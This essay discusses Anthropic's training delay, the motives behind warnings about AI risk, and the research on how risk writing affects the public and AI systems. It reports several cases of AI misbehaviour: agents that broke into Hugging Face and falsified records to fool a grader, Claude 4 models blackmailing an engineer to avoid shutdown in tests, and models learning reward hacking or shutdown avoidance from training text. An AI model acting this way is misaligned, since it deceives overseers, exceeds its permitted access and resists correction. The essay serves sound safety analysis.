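On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies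 are rarely more than a few months apart.

If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay meant giving up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

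The delay looks smaller when measured in money. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so it lost only what the new one would have added. At its third-quarter rate, the company earns about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the new model would have raised that by a fifth, which is a guess, six weeks without it would cost about $1.6 billion. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold any shares to the public. It must pay for most of its reserved computing power even if that power goes unused, but it can presumably use idle chips to serve customers.

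The purpose of the delay matters as much as its cost. Model weights are Anthropic's most valuable property, and a company that cared only about profit would also want to protect them from theft. Sacks made a related point in September, when he wrote that developers face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers prefer reliable models anyway. The table assumes that the pretender places zero value on the security work, but these business reasons would make that value positive. If it were 4 units, the pretender would still come out 1 unit ahead after the long delay, so the delay would no longer distinguish the two companies.

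Outsiders can verify very little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to go ahead. The best outside evidence that something changed is the October filing, because false statements in such a filing can bring lawsuits. *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a wire story carried by NDTV, reports that the filing already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model, apparently the same delay. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something.

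Evaluators working inside the company could check the dates. Anthropic has let some in, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative also questions METR's independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Before Amodei's September essay, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. If Anthropic published its training dates in advance, outsiders could at least see when it missed one.

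The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, the largest on record. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83, that they ended the first day at $97.17, and that it raised more than $107 billion, including the private placement. A sceptic will notice that the company disclosed the delay as a business risk before the sale and presented it as leadership afterwards, when bad news could no longer lower the price it received.

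The order of events also supports the kinder reading. Buyers could read about the delay before they bought. Amodei had called for an industry slowdown in September. Hindustan Times noted that the furore at that point could have led the underwriters to cut the valuation or postpone the sale. That was an odd risk to take if he was using fear to sell shares.

Anthropic's share price doesn't settle whether risk talk is marketing. The stock rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, to $106.45. The seven founders still owned about a tenth of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so the day's rise made them about $26 billion richer on paper. They plainly had a reason to care about the price after the listing as well as before it. But investors had known about a delay for five weeks, and the essay contained much else. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE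 Global Indexes* reports that the stock joined a major index at that day's close, which obliged some funds to buy it whatever they thought of the essay. The shares had also been volatile since the debut, falling below the offer price and then recovering, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

One delay is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, and a longer record would be better. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed conduct that worried him, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the dropping of Anthropic's promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that a model was safe enough. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, such as holding back a powerful model called Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and remarked that people could suggest an ulterior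 motive for each. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had cost the company a lot, but thought that other considerations had forced it to make several of them.

### If someone proved the motive

Suppose a leaked memo showed that Anthropic warned about AI only to sell more of it. The company would look dishonest, but AI would be as dangerous as before. Similarly, if a man who sells fire extinguishers says he can smell smoke in your kitchen, his motive is a good reason to check for yourself, but it doesn't affect whether there is a fire.

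Bayes' rule shows how far the memo should change anyone's mind. Suppose you put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent before you heard Amodei, and raised it to 8 percent because he seemed to know what he was talking about. If you then learn that he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, his warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and you should go back to 5 percent. You have no reason to go to zero, because the original 5 percent didn't depend on his word.

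Some of the evidence doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. The American Conservative describes how the Hugging Face attack began in July 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, was testing an unreleased model on its ability to exploit software flaws. The agents began to communicate through a shared software repository and together broke into Hugging Face's platform, where they expected to find some of the answers. They then altered the record of what they had done to deceive the automated grader. It is debatable whether such behaviour would lead to catastrophe in a far more capable system, but asking who profits from the argument can't settle it. The same applies to Huang, who may still be right about 2030 even though Nvidia sold more chips when AI companies hurried.

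## What stressing risk does to audiences and to AI systems

An optimist with honest motives could still do harm by writing mostly about danger. Critics say such writing distracts people from the problems AI is already causing, or leaves them too discouraged to do anything. Jensen Huang says it scares off investors. Some researchers also worry that AI systems may learn to turn against people, because companies train them on internet text that includes many descriptions of AI doing so.

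### Extinction and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the first complaint on 10,800 people, most of them American. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the items consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times.

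In the first experiment, the items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points, whereas those ratings should have fallen if the items had crowded out present harms. In the third experiment, the largest, the two increases were 0.25 and 0.12, though the second could easily be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. A small spillover like this would be expected under the affect heuristic, since a bad feeling about AI should make all its harms seem worse.

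Only the second experiment suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from present harms. Participants who had read about it rated the significance of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that was borderline statistically significant after correction. The third experiment did not reproduce this result. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and testing that many is likely to produce a few chance results. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

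People can rate every AI risk as more worrying on a survey, but a parliamentary committee that spends its morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against the simple claim that stressing future risks distracts individuals from present harms, but considers it an open question whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. An experiment using five headlines also can't show the effects of years of coverage.

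*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the institutional argument, which holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that these draw attention from the harm AI is doing now. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about where AI was heading. Even if talk of risk did add to the hype, present harms would not necessarily get less attention, because companies worry about immediate harms that damage their brands. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but executives in many industries do this without mentioning extinction.

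### Fear and something to do about it

In health research, a fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a study of messages about heavy drinking, describes the leading theory of how fear appeals work, the extended parallel process model. A frightened person can either control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated, or control the fear itself by resisting the message. According to the theory, people are more likely to control the danger when they believe they can do something about it and that it will work.

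The largest summary of the evidence on fear appeals, messages meant to frighten people, is a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues covering 127 articles and 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. On average, people who saw one scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison group (*d* = 0.29). This puts the average person who saw a fear appeal above about 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The effect was larger when the message told people what they could do about the threat, and when it asked them to act once instead of repeatedly.

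Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired, but individual studies have found some. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that opponents argue frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases, and that public health organisations still disagree about whether to use them.

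There is also much less evidence about what frightened people do than about what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. In the only one of these studies that measured behaviour, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without frightening material, and the same share got vaccinated either way.

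Applying this to AI takes some guesswork, because vaccination is unusually easy to ask for. It takes one visit and protects the person who goes. Someone who has just read that superintelligence may kill everyone can write to a legislator, give money or change career, but each of these has only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome. The theory predicts that many readers will try to relieve their fear instead, perhaps by deciding that the writer is a crank. But an engineer who reads that a model sometimes edits the tests that check its code can lock the test files that afternoon. The same subject can therefore motivate one audience and discourage another, and a writer addressing the general public has more need to say what would help.

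Telling readers that disaster is certain implies that nothing will prevent it, and fear appeals should work worst when that is the message. The claim that disaster will follow unless governments act is just as frightening, but it gives readers a reason to want governments to act.

### What the polls can show

Americans have become gloomier about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up for. In all five, more people held a negative view than a positive one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. That ratio of more than five to one was up from about two to one in 2021. When Ipsos asked Americans about AI's effect on society, 17 percent called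 it "extremely bad" and 2 percent "extremely good".

Many Americans also say they worry that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 that Roser quotes, 38 percent were very concerned about this and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. The poll doesn't show how many of them expect extinction, because a person who put the chance at 2 percent could truthfully say she was very concerned, just as a researcher with that estimate could truthfully sign a statement about the risk.

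An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers.

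Warnings about AI may have made the public more concerned, but they came at the same time as the technology. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that among people aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly between 2021 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hundreds of experts signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Surveys taken once or twice a year can't separate the effects of the two. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, also finds a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and attributes it to ChatGPT, and attitudes have moved little since.

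Other polls fit the theory badly. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, Gallup and Bentley University found that American attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026, when the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40. The statement on extinction came out at the start of those two years and the warnings continued afterwards, so attitudes should not have improved if they simply followed the volume of warnings.

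Concern about jobs is a strong rival explanation for pessimism about AI. Pew found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and job loss was already among the main reasons for concern in 2021. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, while age and party made little difference. Fearing for their jobs may make people more pessimistic about AI in general, or people who dislike AI may expect every kind of harm from it.

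Even so, some of the fear about jobs may come from the same people who warn about catastrophe. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, notes that public fears mirror warnings from inside the industry, including Amodei's that AI would cause an "unusually painful" disruption of the job market. Readers' existing worries could also lead editors to print more warnings. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its poll story, put the loss of jobs first, including his own. He mentioned the 1984 film *The Terminator* when he talked about machines killing people.

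Differences between countries don't show whether writing about AI risk makes people nervous either. Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Risk writing could explain roughly this pattern, since much of the best-known work is in English. But the pattern could also arise if people in rich countries thought they had more to lose.

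Experiments are better evidence of cause, and those of Hoes and Gilardi show that headlines about existential risk make people take it more seriously, at least while they are answering a questionnaire. Risk writers have probably influenced the public, but nobody knows how much, and the public has not simply despaired. Ipsos reports that the same people are often both excited and nervous, and CBS News found that most Americans expect medical and scientific breakthroughs from AI and that very few want to stop it altogether. They would rather slow it down, which is close to what Amodei says he wants.

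### Whether gloom frightens investors

Huang complained in January 2026 that gloomy talk discouraged investment in AI. The critics who call extinction a distraction often say instead that talk of it attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. Both effects could exist, but at most one can outweigh the other.

The biggest spenders on AI showed no sign of being scared off by talk of its risks. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2025 at about $410 billion. In March 2026, Birnbaum reported that the four planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year, over 50% more. By October, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown. Fortune's figures for the four companies' spending plans that month add up to as much as $740 billion.

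These totals rule out a collapse in investment but not a smaller loss. If the companies would have planned $720 billion in March without the warnings, instead of $650 billion, then the warnings reduced planned spending by $70 billion, and the total would still have shown a boom. The four companies also employ people who can judge the technology for themselves. A hospital deciding whether to buy its first AI system, or a pension fund considering an investment in a start-up, might be easier to scare, and their decisions barely affect the totals.

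Public hostility could hold back investment more directly by stopping construction. The Quinnipiac poll that Birnbaum describes found that 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. But the main reasons people gave were electricity costs, water use and noise, which they could object to without having read about superintelligence.

Whether less investment would be bad is a separate question. If Huang turned out to be right, someone who wants AI to advance more slowly would count that as a success.

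### Training AI on stories about AI

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. If most of what it has learned about AI assistants involves lying and resisting shutdown, it may predict that an AI assistant does these things. When told that it is an AI assistant, it may act on that prediction. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

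Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a harmless example of the mechanism. Researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German, although nobody had shown it an example of Pangolin doing so. Preliminary work at Anthropic found that training a model on documents about reward hacking made it more likely to hack rewards. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's papers, probably because its training data included transcripts from that research.

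Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is likely real. He has noticed that the ways AI systems misbehave closely match what people on the internet had predicted. The predictions may have been good, researchers may find only the behaviour they look for, or the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour.

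Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the text that mentioned AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1 percent of artificial documents added. For one model, these documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, they described AI systems behaving well.

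The researchers then described a situation to each model and asked it to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. They had written the artificial documents around some of these questions and kept the rest separate. Before any training as an assistant, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Questions the documents were based on | Other questions |
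|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

As the bottom row shows, documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices by at least four-fifths, even on questions that none of the documents had covered. Documents about misaligned AI raised misaligned choices by only six points, from 45 to 51 percent, on the questions they were based on, and did not raise them on the others. A model choosing at random between two options would score 50 percent, so the model went from slightly better than guessing to about the same.

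The second row is the best evidence that existing writing about AI does harm, but it doesn't show which writing is responsible. The filter removed about 9 percent of the training documents, including science fiction, news and general discussion of AI as well as warnings from researchers. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between 45 and 31 percent is due to the warnings. Any one writer's share must be very small. For comparison, the artificial documents contained about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the main training stage, equal to about 38,000 books of 100,000 words each.

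Tice and colleagues then trained all four models as assistants in the same way. The benefit of the good examples lasted, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AI now did better than the ordinary model too, perhaps because it is easier to train a model out of behaviour it already recognises. But the harm from the bad examples lasted when the researchers put them near the end of the first stage of training instead of throughout.

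These models were far behind the best of their time, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test with a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but left out safety training because it might have hidden a difference.

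On questions like those in the first study, the three copies came out in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted for itself, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to the model and so easier for it to learn about later. It also acknowledges that it may have used too few documents to see an effect.

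Anthropic has more confidence in the hypothesis. In tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. They think the model treated an unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and did what it had learned an AI would do in one. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as this explanation would predict. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

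Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour. In a public statement quoted by The Next Web (2026), Anthropic was less guarded and blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't quite establish that such text was the cause, because good stories could improve a model even if bad ones hadn't made it worse.

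The same work suggests that the problem is fairly easy to reduce, whatever its cause. The researchers trained a model on a small set of conversations in which it advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour in these tests fell to about zero. Companies also choose the training text, so they can filter out stories about villainous AI or label them as bad examples. They can do all this without asking anyone to stop writing about risk.

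The remedies themselves use writing about AI risk. In many of the good examples that Tice and colleagues added, the AI considers a harmful action and decides against it, so writing them required a clear idea of that action. They also drew their test questions from texts about AI safety, including the well-known scenario *AI 2027*. Filtering alone helped much less than adding good examples, perhaps because a model that has never encountered deception has not learned to reject it.

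Descriptions of safeguards are more worrying. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, argues that companies should keep discussions of security measures out of the training text. A model would then have to work out for itself how to get round them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposes it. The details that make a warning useful to an engineer could also help a misaligned model, so the writer has a reason to be careful that doesn't apply to general warnings.

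### The case for describing the benefits

Amodei argued in his 2024 essay that fear can motivate people but that they also need hope. The research on fear appeals supports a slightly different point, that frightened people respond better when they know what to do. A description of a world without cancer doesn't include that guidance, but it may help by giving groups that disagree about the dangers something they all want to protect.

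Bostrom turned to the benefits of AI in *Deep Utopia*, after his warnings had found an audience. If machines could do every job and technology had solved life's practical problems, people would lose their work and also the reasons for much else they do. Exercise would be pointless if a pill kept everyone fit, and parents might wonder why they should raise their children themselves if a machine did it better. Bostrom spends much of the book on what could still give such lives a purpose. He had once thought a vague sense of what success would bring was enough, but when he looked more closely he found problems it had hidden.

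In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill makes the more ambitious argument that people who want to improve the long-term future have concentrated too much on whether humanity survives and too little on how good the future will be if it does. In the model described earlier, the expected value of the future is (1 − *p*) × *V*, where *p* is the probability of disaster. Here *V* is a fraction of the best future people could achieve. If *p* is 20 percent and *V* is 10 percent, the expected value is 0.08. Removing all risk of disaster would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much.

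The result depends on *V* being low. MacAskill defends a low value by arguing that a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds, could prevent a rich and peaceful civilisation from achieving most of what it might have. Someone who thinks a rich and peaceful civilisation is already close to the best possible might set *V* at 90 percent. Removing the risk would then gain 0.18 and perfecting the future only 0.08. A large possible gain also does not mean that a year of work would achieve much of it, and it is even harder to say how to improve a civilisation's values than how to stop a model from cheating.

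Much of MacAskill's series is about how humanity could survive and still go wrong, for example by letting a few people take power and make their own values permanent. He isn't asking for cheerful essays, and his argument gives people who are confident of survival another reason to write about failure.

Appealing visions risk making people complacent. In the experiment by Efendic and colleagues, people who read that a technology was highly beneficial also came to see it as less risky. Similarly, a reader of an essay about AI ending disease may come away thinking AI is safer than it is.

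Imagining success can also reduce effort. In a 1991 study of women in a weight-loss programme, the psychologists Gabriele Oettingen and Thomas Wadden found that those who expected to succeed lost more weight than the others, but those with the most positive daydreams about success lost less. In later experiments, Oettingen asked people to imagine a wish coming true and then to think about what stood in the way. People who believed they could succeed became more committed to the goal, and people who doubted it became less committed. If readers of essays about AI respond in the same way, describing the benefits and then the failures that could prevent them will motivate readers who think the failures are avoidable, but the writer will first have to persuade the others that the failures can be avoided.
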